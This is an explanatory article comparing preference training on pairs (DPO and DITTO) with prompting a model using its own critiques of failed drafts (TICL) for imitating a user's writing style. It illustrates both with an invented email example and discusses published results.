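# A model's critiques of its own failed outputs as feedback in the prompt, compared with training on preference pairs

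## Two ways to learn from a failed output

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. Apart from some randomness, its output depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed from one request to the next. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it begins to answer. After a bad output, people can try to get a better one by changing either the weights or the prompt.

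Suppose, as an invented example, that a user called Ana writes short, blunt emails. Ana asks a model to draft one and gets this:

> Dear Tom, I hope this message finds you well. Unfortunately, I will no longer be available on Thursday. Would it be possible to move our meeting to Friday at 10:00 a.m.? Additionally, I would be grateful if you could bring the budget. Kind regards, Ana

Ana's own email for the same occasion reads:

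> Tom, can't do Thursday. Friday at 10? Bring the budget. Ana

Every fact in the draft is right, but Ana would never send it. Real models fail similarly. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* that GPT-4o relied on formal connectives such as "additionally" and "therefore" even when the prompt included samples of the writer's own texts. Ana's email is a reference output, a known good output for the task. The model's draft can serve as a negative sample, an example of what to avoid.

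One way to learn from the failure is to store the two emails as a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same task with one marked as better. Preference training then adjusts the model's weights to make the better output more likely relative to the worse one. A single pair would hardly change the model, but after training on enough of them, it should draft blunt emails for Ana with nothing about her style in the prompt. In the older method, developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs, and then train the language model to write outputs that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

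The other way is in-context learning, which adapts a model's behaviour through text in its prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. The model compares the two emails and explains how they differ. It might write, "The draft opens with a pleasantry and pads every request. The user starts with the bare name, asks directly and stops." Ana's email, the failed draft and this explanation then go into the prompt for the next email.

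### How long the feedback lasts

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that improve through written feedback and sorts them by when the feedback takes effect. A note that step 3 of a calculation contains an error can redirect the current attempt without affecting the next problem. If a program saves the note and adds it to later prompts, the note becomes a kind of memory. Training can also build the feedback into the model's weights, where it affects every later answer.

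Tayal and colleagues use the running example of a coding agent, a model that works on a software problem by itself. It writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises, all within one episode. Developers may later collect its successful and failed attempts for preference training. The same error message then has different effects at different times, which is why Tayal and colleagues sort feedback by time rather than by its source.

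Ana's explanation is a middle case because it is kept in a saved prompt. Saving feedback is risky, since a bad lesson in memory spreads its mistake to later tasks. But Ana can at least read the prompt and delete a wrong sentence, which nobody can do with a change that training spreads over billions of weights.

Prompting is also more accessible than training, because anyone who can use a model can write a prompt for it, while changing the weights requires either a downloadable model or a service from the model's owner. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). On May 7, 2026, it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and on July 2 it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will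 run until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

### What a preference pair leaves open

Tayal and colleagues call preference training the maximal compression of verbal feedback, because it reduces a judgement between two responses to a single number. They are right about the judgement, but the preference pair still contains both emails in full, including any difference in wording that an explanation could mention. It doesn't show which differences matter. Ana's email differs from the draft in length, greeting, contractions, sign-off and time format, but the label "better" applies to the whole text.

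OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization* shows a preference pair stored as a record with fields for the input, a preferred output and a non-preferred output. In the example, someone asks how cold San Francisco is today. The non-preferred answer is one sentence saying that it is not very cold, and the preferred one adds the morning clouds, a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F. The preferred answer may be better because it gives figures or because it is longer, but the record has no field for the reason.

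Training may discard what annotators provide beyond a simple choice between two answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes an early project in which annotators rated each preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the ratings to a binary signal. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Ana's pair is unusual because the better text is a reference. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that comparisons omit, among other things, the degree of a preference and the reasons for it.

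Adding more preference pairs may not stop a model from learning accidental differences between responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why. It divides the features of a response into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it; verbosity is a common example. DPO fits whatever weighting of the differences best predicts the winner, and it can reduce its error by using either kind. A spurious feature can predict the winner directly, as when the favoured answers tend to be long. It can also occur together with a core feature and receive weight that should go to the core feature. Both effects come from the distribution of the data, so more pairs from the same source do not remove them. If Ana typed all her sample emails on a phone, training could favour her typos along with her bluntness.

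Moya and colleagues' remedy still uses pairs. It adds ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features, with each response equally likely to be labeled the winner. For Ana, a tie would be the same blunt email with and without the typos. Pairs can therefore indirectly convey the missing information that typos are irrelevant, provided somebody knows this beforehand and can produce the second version.

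People may need to give less feedback if they state their preferences in words. In tests of *LILO* (2025), a method that searches for a good solution with guidance from a decision-maker, one statement in natural language could outperform as many as 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. Those tests used optimisation problems, so the figure may not apply to email style. *From Weights to Words* (2026) combines the two kinds of feedback. After each either/or choice, annotators see written statements of what the model would infer from it, which they affirm or edit. Ana could then delete "prefers emails with typos".

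### Reasons before an answer and explanations after a failure

A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples, such as five requests and the emails Ana wrote in response. Each example may include a rationale, which is written reasoning that supports its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning step by step before it answers. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) calls this order "explain-then-predict" and distinguishes it from "predict-then-explain", where the answer comes first. Only reasoning written before the answer can change it, because the model generates each word based on the words before it.

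The explanation of Ana's failed draft has a different purpose from either. The model writes it after a failure, with the reference in view, for use on another task. Cho and colleagues make the same distinction. Their explanations extract the differences between a reference and a negative sample, and are not an intermediate step towards an answer.

Such an explanation supplies the statement that the pair lacks, but the statement may be false. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) requires critiques of video captions to be accurate, complete and constructive. A constructive critique describes how to fix the problem. An explanation of Ana's draft could be inaccurate, for example by claiming that Ana never addresses people by name when her email shows that she does. It could be incomplete, mentioning the greeting but not the padding. It could also fail to be constructive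 by saying only that the tone is off.

Some errors are harder to catch because the explanation sounds right. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale for a choice may not identify what produced it. A model might write that Ana keeps emails short out of respect for her colleagues' time. Nothing in the two texts supports this, and a later email to a grieving client could go badly if the model relied on that explanation.

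*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the source of an explanation matters. The researchers gave a model a prompt containing six questions it had answered wrongly, with the correct answers, and then tested it on new questions. Some versions of the prompt also explained each correct answer. These explanations were written either by the model being tested or by GPT-4o-mini, which received a different instruction. The table shows average percentage accuracy across four models.

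| Task | No explanations | Self-written | Written by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 79.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 70.1 |
| Spotting sarcasm (SNARKS) | 58.7 | 55.6 | 80.1 |
| True-or-false logic (Boolean Expressions) | 67.1 | 87.7 | 90.0 |
| Judging causes in a story (Causal Judgment) | 61.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
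| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.4 | 69.0 | 76.8 |

Self-written explanations beat having none on two of six tasks, and explanations from GPT-4o-mini did so on five. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who writes the explanations, because the instruction changed along with the writer and GPT-4o-mini was one of the four models tested. The models are also old and mostly small. Still, the content of the explanations clearly mattered. When Dhaini and colleagues shuffled GPT-4o-mini's explanations so that they no longer matched their examples, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average compared with a selected set of matched ones. Shuffling self-written explanations lowered accuracy by about 4 points, which may be only because they had helped less to begin with.

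Some preferences cannot be put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting which texts people reward. One uses programs and written criteria, and the other uses a model trained directly on the texts and the outcomes. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, people could put at least 85% of the preference into words. In humour, creative writing and peer review, the share was between 61% and 85%. These are the preferences of editors, reviewers and crowds, so the percentages do not transfer to one person's emails. The results do suggest that training on pairs could pick up something about Ana's style that no critique would mention. Using critiques in the prompt partly makes up for this, because the prompt also contains Ana's full email and the model can imitate what the critique leaves out.

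### Three sources of knowledge about failure

Both methods require something to identify the draft as a failure. This can be the model's own judgment, an outside check or score, or a comparison with a reference output, and the choice matters a lot.

A model relying on its own opinion would reread the draft to Tom and decide whether it was any good. But whatever led the model to write "I hope this message finds you well" may also lead it to approve of the phrase. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that no amount of internal feedback can reveal a fact the model lacks. A model judge, a language model that compares or scores outputs, does not necessarily solve this problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with a user's feedback against revisions made without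 it. The revisions without feedback fixed the user's problem less often, but the model judge still preferred them in most settings.

An outside check can find failures without relying on the model's own judgment. Software tests can show that a program fails, and a script can compare the number of words in Ana's draft with a limit. But a check may give little detail. A model can't learn about the pleasantries from a word count of 45 against a limit of 15, and a draft could meet the limit and still sound nothing like Ana. More detailed output, such as an error message, narrows the search for a cause, but Tayal and colleagues note that a model may receive an accurate error message and still blame the wrong part of its work. Someone also has to be able to write the check, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for tone.

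A reference output lets the model compare its failure with a success. If the model can see Ana's email, it doesn't have to guess whether she likes pleasantries in this kind of message. Dhaini and colleagues found some evidence that this helps. Self-written explanations were more useful on average when the model knew the correct answer than when it was justifying its own wrong answer. But a reference is only one of many possible good outputs. Ana might have been just as happy with the greeting "Morning Tom", but a model that sees only her one email may write that greetings are forbidden.

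## DITTO: training on preference pairs built from a few examples

Ana could probably find seven old emails to show a model, but she is unlikely to label the thousands of pairs of drafts that preference training usually takes. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposed DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), which builds the pairs without her labeling them. The model writes its own versions of emails that Ana has already written, and training treats hers as better every time. Because the model can write as many versions as the developer likes, a handful of examples can yield hundreds of pairs. DITTO therefore learns from failed outputs without any explanation of what is wrong with them, which makes it a natural alternative to critiques in the prompt.

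### How DITTO makes its pairs

Each of Ana's emails needs a matching prompt, such as "Ask Tom to move Thursday's meeting and bring the budget." Training then goes through these steps, with the settings that Shaikh and colleagues used for seven texts per user:

1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce Ana's emails from their prompts. This stage stops early so that the model does not simply memorise them.
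2. The model writes ten emails for each prompt, which gives 70 negative samples.
3. A program forms preference pairs. Ana's email beats any sample for the same prompt, and a sample from a later version of the model beats one from an earlier version.
4. DPO updates the weights on batches of about 24 pairs. The model writes new samples every ten updates, and training ends after 40.

In each batch, 70% of the pairs are "online" comparisons between Ana's email and a sample from the latest round. Another 20% are "replay" comparisons between her email and an older sample. The remaining 10% are "intermodel" comparisons between a newer sample and an older one.

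Replay stops old mistakes from coming back. Suppose an early version of the model opened with "I hope this message finds you well", but the latest samples no longer contain the phrase. Online pairs alone would then do nothing to keep it away. Intermodel pairs guard against memorization. If all texts except Ana's seven emails counted as equally bad, training would push the model towards reciting those seven. Intermodel pairs rank newer drafts above older ones, which lowers the probability of the old drafts more than that of the new ones. This ranking relies on the model getting better each round, which Shaikh and colleagues generally observed but cannot guarantee.

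### The DPO loss

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists DPO and DITTO as two separate alternatives to reinforcement learning, but DITTO only supplies the pairs, and DPO still does the training. DPO comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For one pair, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

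- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred text (the winner) and $y_l$ the other text (the loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. The $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. In DITTO, this is the model at the end of step 1. It has nothing to do with a reference output.
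- $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of the two probabilities. It is positive if preference training has made the text more likely and negative if it has made the text less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the scale. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The logarithms are natural ones.

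The formula is derived from the older method, which uses a separate reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that people prefer one text to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to produce texts with high rewards while staying close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that, for the best such model, the reward of a text equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both texts in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels from the difference between their rewards. That difference can then be computed from the two language models' probabilities, without a separate reward model.

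Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the log-ratio is +2 for Ana's email and −3 for the model's draft. The model in training then gives Ana's email about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and gives the draft about a twentieth. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the model in effect predicts a 62% chance that Ana's email is the preferred one, and the loss is about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. (The DITTO experiments used $\beta = 0.05$, which would give a probability of 0.56 for the same log-ratios.)

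The next update adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of Ana's email and lower that of the draft. The update is scaled by the remaining error, 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, so pairs the model still ranks wrongly have more influence. Supervised fine-tuning would only raise the probability of Ana's email. The model uses the same weights for every text, so either kind of update also changes what it writes to people other than Tom, which is the purpose of training.

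However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two texts, and the gap can widen while both probabilities fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely. The effect tends to be stronger when the model's internal representations of the two texts are more alike. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also describes a tendency for the probabilities of both texts to fall towards zero. This could become a problem for DITTO late in training, when the samples should increasingly resemble the user's own texts.

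### Tests on twenty authors

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on two collections built for identifying authors. CMCC contains texts by 21 students on six controversial topics, and the experiment used only the emails and blog posts. One prompt asks for about 500 words on Denver's decision to legalise small amounts of marijuana. CCAT consists of Reuters news articles, and its prompts supply the opening sentence of an article. The researchers picked ten authors from each collection and trained on seven texts per author. The test prompts could be on quite different subjects, such as whether the Catholic Church should change.

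Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate version of Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion weights, for each author. To reduce the computation, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + AB$, and training changes only the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the rank of 16 used here means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The researchers also tried training all the weights for a few authors and saw no significant difference.

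The model judge, GPT-4, compared two outputs with a held-out text by the author and chose the more similar one. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other six.

| Method | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO (Mistral) | 71.67% | 82.50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only (Mistral) | 56.78% | 73.89% |
| SPIN, an earlier method that also trains on the model's own samples (Mistral) | 51.56% | 62.13% |
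| Author's seven texts in the prompt (GPT-4) | 63.89% | 53.70% |
| Author's seven texts in the prompt (Mistral) | 46.89% | 40.37% |
| No information about the author (GPT-4) | 31.89% | 19.35% |
| No information about the author (Mistral) | 27.33% | 18.06% |

These averages are slightly inflated for the better methods, because two of the seven competitors had no information about the author. On CMCC, DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with a few-shot prompt was not statistically significant. The judge also makes mistakes. It was right about 82% of the time when distinguishing a CMCC author's text from another author's text on the same topic. It was right about 99% of the time when the alternative was GPT-4's own writing, so it does not seem to have favoured GPT-4 much.

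A more serious limit is that the few-shot prompts contained only good texts. DITTO learned from hundreds of failed outputs and the prompted models saw none, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of seeing failures.

The researchers then removed or changed parts of DITTO and measured the win rate on CMCC. The full method scored 70.1%. The win rate fell to 57.3% when the model wrote all its negative samples at the start. Much of the benefit therefore comes from updating the comparisons to reflect the model's current mistakes. Removing replay pairs lowered the win rate to 63.6%, and removing intermodel pairs lowered it to 68.1%.

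The worst result, 45.8%, came from replacing the reference model with the latest version in every round. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting. Based on the formula, this could happen because a new reference model resets both log-ratios to zero. Pairs that the model had already learned then affect the weights at half strength again, and nothing keeps the model close to its starting point.

Going from one user text to three improved the win rate by about 12% in relative terms, but going to seven increased the total gain only to about 15%.

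### The user study

To check the results with people, Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 participants on Twitter, many of them PhD students with prompting experience. Each participant chose four email tasks and wrote two emails for each of two of them. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed nearly half of it. The researchers used each person's four emails for training and the other two tasks for testing. Participants then compared outputs from five methods without knowing which method had produced each one.

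| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO (Mistral) | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only (Mistral) | 55.5% |
| Participant's four emails in the prompt (GPT-4) | 51.6% |
| Participant's own written instructions (GPT-4) | 46.9% |
| No information about the participant (GPT-4) | 27.3% |

There were 320 comparisons, so DITTO won 88 of its 128. Its lead over every other method was statistically significant. These are the strongest results in the paper, because the people judging the emails were the people whose style the models had to match. They also show that participants could not easily put their preferences into words. Prompting GPT-4 with their instructions did slightly worse than showing it four emails, even though participants could revise the instructions after seeing the output. GPT-4 did worse than DITTO partly because it used stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well"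 more often, even with the participant's emails in the prompt.

A smaller experiment compared demonstrations, the paper's term for texts the user supplies, with ordinary preference pairs. One of the paper's authors wrote four emails for DITTO and labeled 500 pairs of outputs from Mistral. Training on the 500 pairs with DPO brought the model no closer to DITTO's results. The pairs helped when the outputs came from a version of Mistral already fine-tuned on the four emails, but matching DITTO would have taken more than 500 of them.

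The likely reason is that neither output in a pair resembled what the person wanted. If Ana chooses between two padded, polite drafts, we learn little from her choice about the blunt email she would have written. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the result comes from one person with an unusually playful style (one of the emails announces "EYE SCREAM" for the weekend).

### What per-user training costs

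DITTO took 15 minutes to train on seven texts using one data-centre GPU, compared with 2 minutes for supervised fine-tuning. The provider also has to keep a separate adapter for each user. Adapters take little storage, and *S-LoRA* (2023) presents a system for serving thousands of them at once, but unlike a prompt, an adapter works only with the model it was trained on.

A model that specialises in one person's writing may lose other abilities. Some DITTO models answered programming requests with "I have no idea how to write code." For one randomly chosen author, the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 31% to 13%. Shaikh and colleagues fixed this by asking the original model, before each task, whether the specialised version was suitable. They switched the adapter off when it was not, and the score returned to 31%. This works for programming because a coding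 problem is easy to distinguish from Ana's correspondence. It would help less with an email that needed both her style and careful reasoning.

Performance also declined after more than six rounds of training, although four rounds were better than one. Shaikh and colleagues think overfitting is the likely cause. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *EDITORS Know Your Style!* that fine-tuning on one author's texts can also lead a model to memorise passages. For Ana, that could mean an old client's details turning up in a new email.

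DITTO's central assumption is that the user's text is always better than the model's. This is reasonable at the start, when the model's drafts are generic. But the argument for it is about averages, and Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that a particular sample may be better than the user's text it is paired with. For example, Ana may have written one of her seven emails in a bad mood. Shaikh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, DITTO can produce a model whose outputs the user would rate above the original demonstrations. If that happened, DITTO would keep labeling the better texts as losers.

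### Preference training from few examples since 2024

The win rates above were measured with Mistral 7B and GPT-4 in early 2024, so they don't show whether training beats prompting today. Cho and colleagues have since beaten DITTO with prompts that contain failed drafts and explanations. In *HyPerAlign*, Gârbacea and Tan (2025) had a model write a description of each author and put it in the prompt. An untrained Mistral 7B given these descriptions won about 67% of comparisons with DITTO on both CMCC and CCAT. But the model judge used the same descriptions as criteria, so its judgments partly measured whether the outputs followed their prompts.

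Other researchers have tried to build better pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark what they disliked in 277 responses, then had the model that wrote the responses revise them to address the objections. A model trained on pairs of original and revised responses received an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 1612 from human judges, compared with 1465 for a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. That gap corresponds to winning about 70% of the time, but the ratings come from only 263 comparisons among seven models. Unlike the texts in DITTO's pairs, the original and the revision differ mainly in what somebody objected to, which is an advantage. The similarity also caused problems, because DPO sometimes ruined the model when the two texts in each pair differed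 by a single edit. A variant of the loss worked better.

DITTO learns from the contrast between expert texts and the model's own, an idea that belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reviews the theory and explains why plain imitation can fall short. In the worst case, its losses grow with the square of the task's length. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) use this contrast to learn an explicit reward over a small set of features of a response. A developer can read such a reward, whereas DITTO's is implicit in billions of weights. The explicit reward improved results both when used to choose among finished outputs and when used to guide further training.

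In more recent work on supervised training, Wang and colleagues try to separate an author's style from the author's subjects. They first train an adapter on the author's texts after another model has rewritten them in neutral language. They use this adapter to find which directions in the model's internal activity carry content, then block the strongest of these while training a second adapter on the original texts. Their models imitated authors more closely than rival methods did and copied less from the training texts.

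Researchers still use DITTO for small datasets. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10 to 100 examples of appropriate behaviour in Arab countries and tested it with multiple-choice questions on the subject. DITTO and supervised fine-tuning both did better than DPO on ordinary preference pairs, which agrees with the 2024 finding that a few good examples are more useful than a few comparisons. None of the three methods matched training on the full dataset of more than 31,000 pairs.

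## Trial-Error-Explain: putting the failed draft and its critique in the prompt

DITTO needs access to a model's weights, which the owners of many strong models do not provide. Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning (TICL), which Cho and colleagues published in April 2025, also compares the user's texts with the model's own versions of them, but does no training. Instead, it puts each failed draft in the prompt, along with the model's explanation of how the draft differs from the user's text. When Cho and colleagues compared TICL directly with DITTO, TICL won most of the time. That comparison has serious problems, but other parts of the experiment are more informative.

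### How the prompt grows

Suppose Ana supplies seven emails, each with the task it was written for. TICL then repeats these steps:

1. A program holds out one email and builds a few-shot prompt from the others.
2. The model writes a draft for the held-out email's task.
3. The model receives the task, Ana's email and the draft. It explains how the draft's style differs from Ana's and gives a yes/no verdict on whether the draft is consistent with her style.
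4. If the verdict is "no", the program stores the draft and the explanation with that email, and they accompany it whenever it appears as an example in a later prompt. If the verdict is "yes", the program discards the draft.
5. The program moves on to the next email. One pass through all seven is an epoch, and Cho and colleagues ran four.

At intervals, the program tests the current prompt on two more of the user's texts, the validation set. A model judge compares the outputs, and the best-performing version of the prompt becomes the final one. Each new email then takes a single request to the model.

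Ana's email to Tom is held out because a model that could see it while drafting could copy it, and there would then be no failure to learn from.

Cho and colleagues designed TICL as a counterpart to trial-and-error fine-tuning, their term for a family of training methods that includes DITTO. The stages correspond as follows.

| Stage | DITTO | TICL |
|---|---|---|
| Get roughly the right behaviour | Supervised fine-tuning on the user's texts | Few-shot prompt containing the user's texts |
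| Produce failures | Ten drafts for every task, then an update | One draft for one task, then an update |
| Learn from them | DPO changes the weights | The draft and its explanation go into the prompt |
| Filter out good drafts | None, since the user's text always wins | Yes/no verdict |
| Choose a version | Training ends after a fixed number of updates | The prompt that does best on validation |

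TICL updates the prompt after every draft because the researchers found that drafts written in one batch tended to fail in the same ways. If seven drafts all open with "I hope this message finds you well", the model learns little from the last six.

The explanation prompt gives the model the role of an editor and lists eight elements of style to compare: length, format, paragraph structure, sentence structure, punctuation, syntax, voice and diction. The model must ignore content, use as few words as possible and give specific examples of how to edit the draft. It explains the differences before giving its verdict, so the explanation can influence the verdict.

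Here is one round for Ana. The program holds out her email to Tom and puts the other six in the prompt. With those in view, the model already writes something shorter than the draft it produced without them:

> Hi Tom, unfortunately I can't make Thursday. Could we move to Friday at 10? Additionally, please bring the budget. Thanks, Ana

The model then compares this with her real email ("Tom, can't do Thursday. Friday at 10? Bring the budget. Ana") and writes:

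> Cut from 21 words to about 11. Open with "Tom", without "Hi". Delete "unfortunately" and "additionally". Replace the polite question with a fragment ("Friday at 10?") and the request with a command. End with "Ana" alone.

The verdict is "no", so the program stores the failed draft and the explanation. Next it holds out another email, perhaps one to a supplier. The prompt for that draft includes the email to Tom, its failed version and the explanation, so the model can leave out "additionally" on its first attempt.

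In the final prompt, each example has up to four parts: the task, the user's text under the heading "Your Writing", any failed drafts under the heading "Stylistically Inconsistent Writing", and a list for each draft of the elements that need correcting. The new task follows the last example, with an instruction to match the user's texts on the same eight elements and avoid the inconsistencies found in the failed drafts.

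### Results for twenty authors

The experiment used the same two collections as DITTO: student emails and essays (CMCC) and Reuters news articles (CCAT). Cho and colleagues chose ten authors from each and divided each author's twelve texts into seven for learning, two for validation and three for testing. They ran TICL on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o was also the judge, choosing which of two candidates was closer in style to five of the author's texts. The table gives win rates in percent, first against DITTO and then against the text the author wrote for the task.

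| Method | DITTO, CMCC | DITTO, CCAT | Author, CMCC | Author, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the author | 9.0 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 42.5 | 76.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot with a style guide | 41.0 | 74.5 | 12.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0 | 82.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude, no information about the author | 12.0 | 54.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Claude, few-shot | 74.0 | 86.5 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
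| Claude, few-shot with a style guide | 71.5 | 90.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 |
| Claude, TICL | 79.5 | 91.5 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| DITTO (Mistral 7B) | – | – | 25.0 | 10.0 |

TICL beat DITTO in 53.0% to 91.5% of comparisons, averaging 76.6%. Against the authors' own texts, it won 28.0% to 57.0%. Cho and colleagues treat 50% as the point where the judge can no longer tell the output from the author's writing. Claude exceeded 50% with TICL on both collections, though on CCAT it had already done so with an ordinary few-shot prompt.

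In the rows with a style guide, the model first describes the author's style, using the same eight elements, and then writes with the description and the texts in the prompt. This did worse than the plain few-shot prompt in six of the eight comparisons, so a description of good texts was not enough to help. TICL's explanations also describe style, but they start from something the model got wrong.

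Cho and colleagues also tried OPRO, a method that repeatedly rewrites an instruction and scores each version. Its outputs never beat an author's own text. This is weak evidence against rewriting instructions, because the prompts used to generate OPRO's final answers contained none of the author's writing.

In one test task, a student had argued that school officials did not invade anyone's privacy by reading a public post about a planned shooting. The essay is full of rhetorical questions. GPT-4o with a few-shot prompt wrote "I hold the firm belief that they were not" and used "hence" and "ultimately". With TICL, it wrote that expecting privacy in such a case "is a bit ironic, don't you think?"

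The averages combine very different results for individual authors. On CMCC, TICL raised Claude's win rate against the real texts for seven of the ten authors, in one case from 5% to 55%. For another author, the rate fell from 40% to 15%. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each author had only three test tasks.

The paper's figures also disagree with each other. For four of TICL's eight win rates, the author-by-author results average to more than the summary table reports: 59.5% instead of 53.0%, 84.5% instead of 79.5%, 60.0% instead of 54.5%, and 30.0% instead of 28.0%. The two tables match for every other method. The mismatch doesn't favor TICL, but a gap of up to 6.5 points is as large as some of the effects in question. The number of comparisons is also uncertain, because the appendix gives 30 per author against the author's own text, but the results include win rates of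 35% and 45%, which 30 comparisons cannot produce.

### How much the explanations contribute

To see which parts of TICL mattered, Cho and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the win rate against the real authors on CMCC.

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.0 | 54.5 |
| First drafts written without example texts | 28.5 | 52.0 |
| Failed drafts without explanations | 23.5 | 46.0 |
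| Last prompt used instead of the best on validation | 22.5 | 54.0 |
| No failed drafts or explanations (few-shot) | 21.0 | 43.5 |

Showing the model its failed drafts helped little without explanations of what was wrong with them. For GPT-4o, the full method raises the score from 21.0 with the few-shot prompt to 31.0, a gain of 10 points. Without explanations, the gain is only 2.5 points, so the explanations account for 75% of it. For Claude, they account for 8.5 of 11 points, or 77%.

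By the same arithmetic, choosing the best prompt on validation accounts for 85% of GPT-4o's gain. Since 75% and 85% add up to more than 100%, the two parts must depend on each other, and the percentages can't be read as shares of a fixed total. GPT-4o's last prompt, with all its explanations, was only 1.5 points better than a few-shot prompt, so the explanations were useful for this model only when validation was used to choose among the prompts. Adding more failures evidently made some prompts worse.

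This also makes the comparison slightly unfair, because TICL's prompt was selected from several versions while the few-shot baseline had only one. Picking the best of several few-shot prompts might have produced some of GPT-4o's gain. Claude's result is less affected, because validation contributed only half a point.

Cho and colleagues never tested explanations without the failed drafts, so we do not know whether the prompt needs the drafts. An explanation such as "Delete 'additionally'" makes sense without one. If the explanations alone work as well, most of the prompt is unnecessary.

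The researchers also had each model write the explanations for the other's drafts. The win rate went from 31.0% to 32.5% when Claude explained GPT-4o's drafts, and from 54.5% to 55.0% when GPT-4o explained Claude's. Neither change was statistically significant. Which of two strong models writes the critique apparently matters little when the user's text is available for comparison.

Swapping the finished prompts between models lowered their win rates. GPT-4o with Claude's prompt won 18.3%, and Claude with GPT-4o's prompt won 42.5%, each slightly below that model's own few-shot result. Cho and colleagues conclude that models learn better from their own failures. This is plausible because a warning against "additionally" is useless to a model that never writes it. But validation had also selected each prompt for the model that built it, and losing that advantage could also explain the drop.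 Either way, Ana would have to rebuild her prompt whenever she changed models, much as a DITTO user would have to retrain an adapter.

### Is the comparison with DITTO fair?

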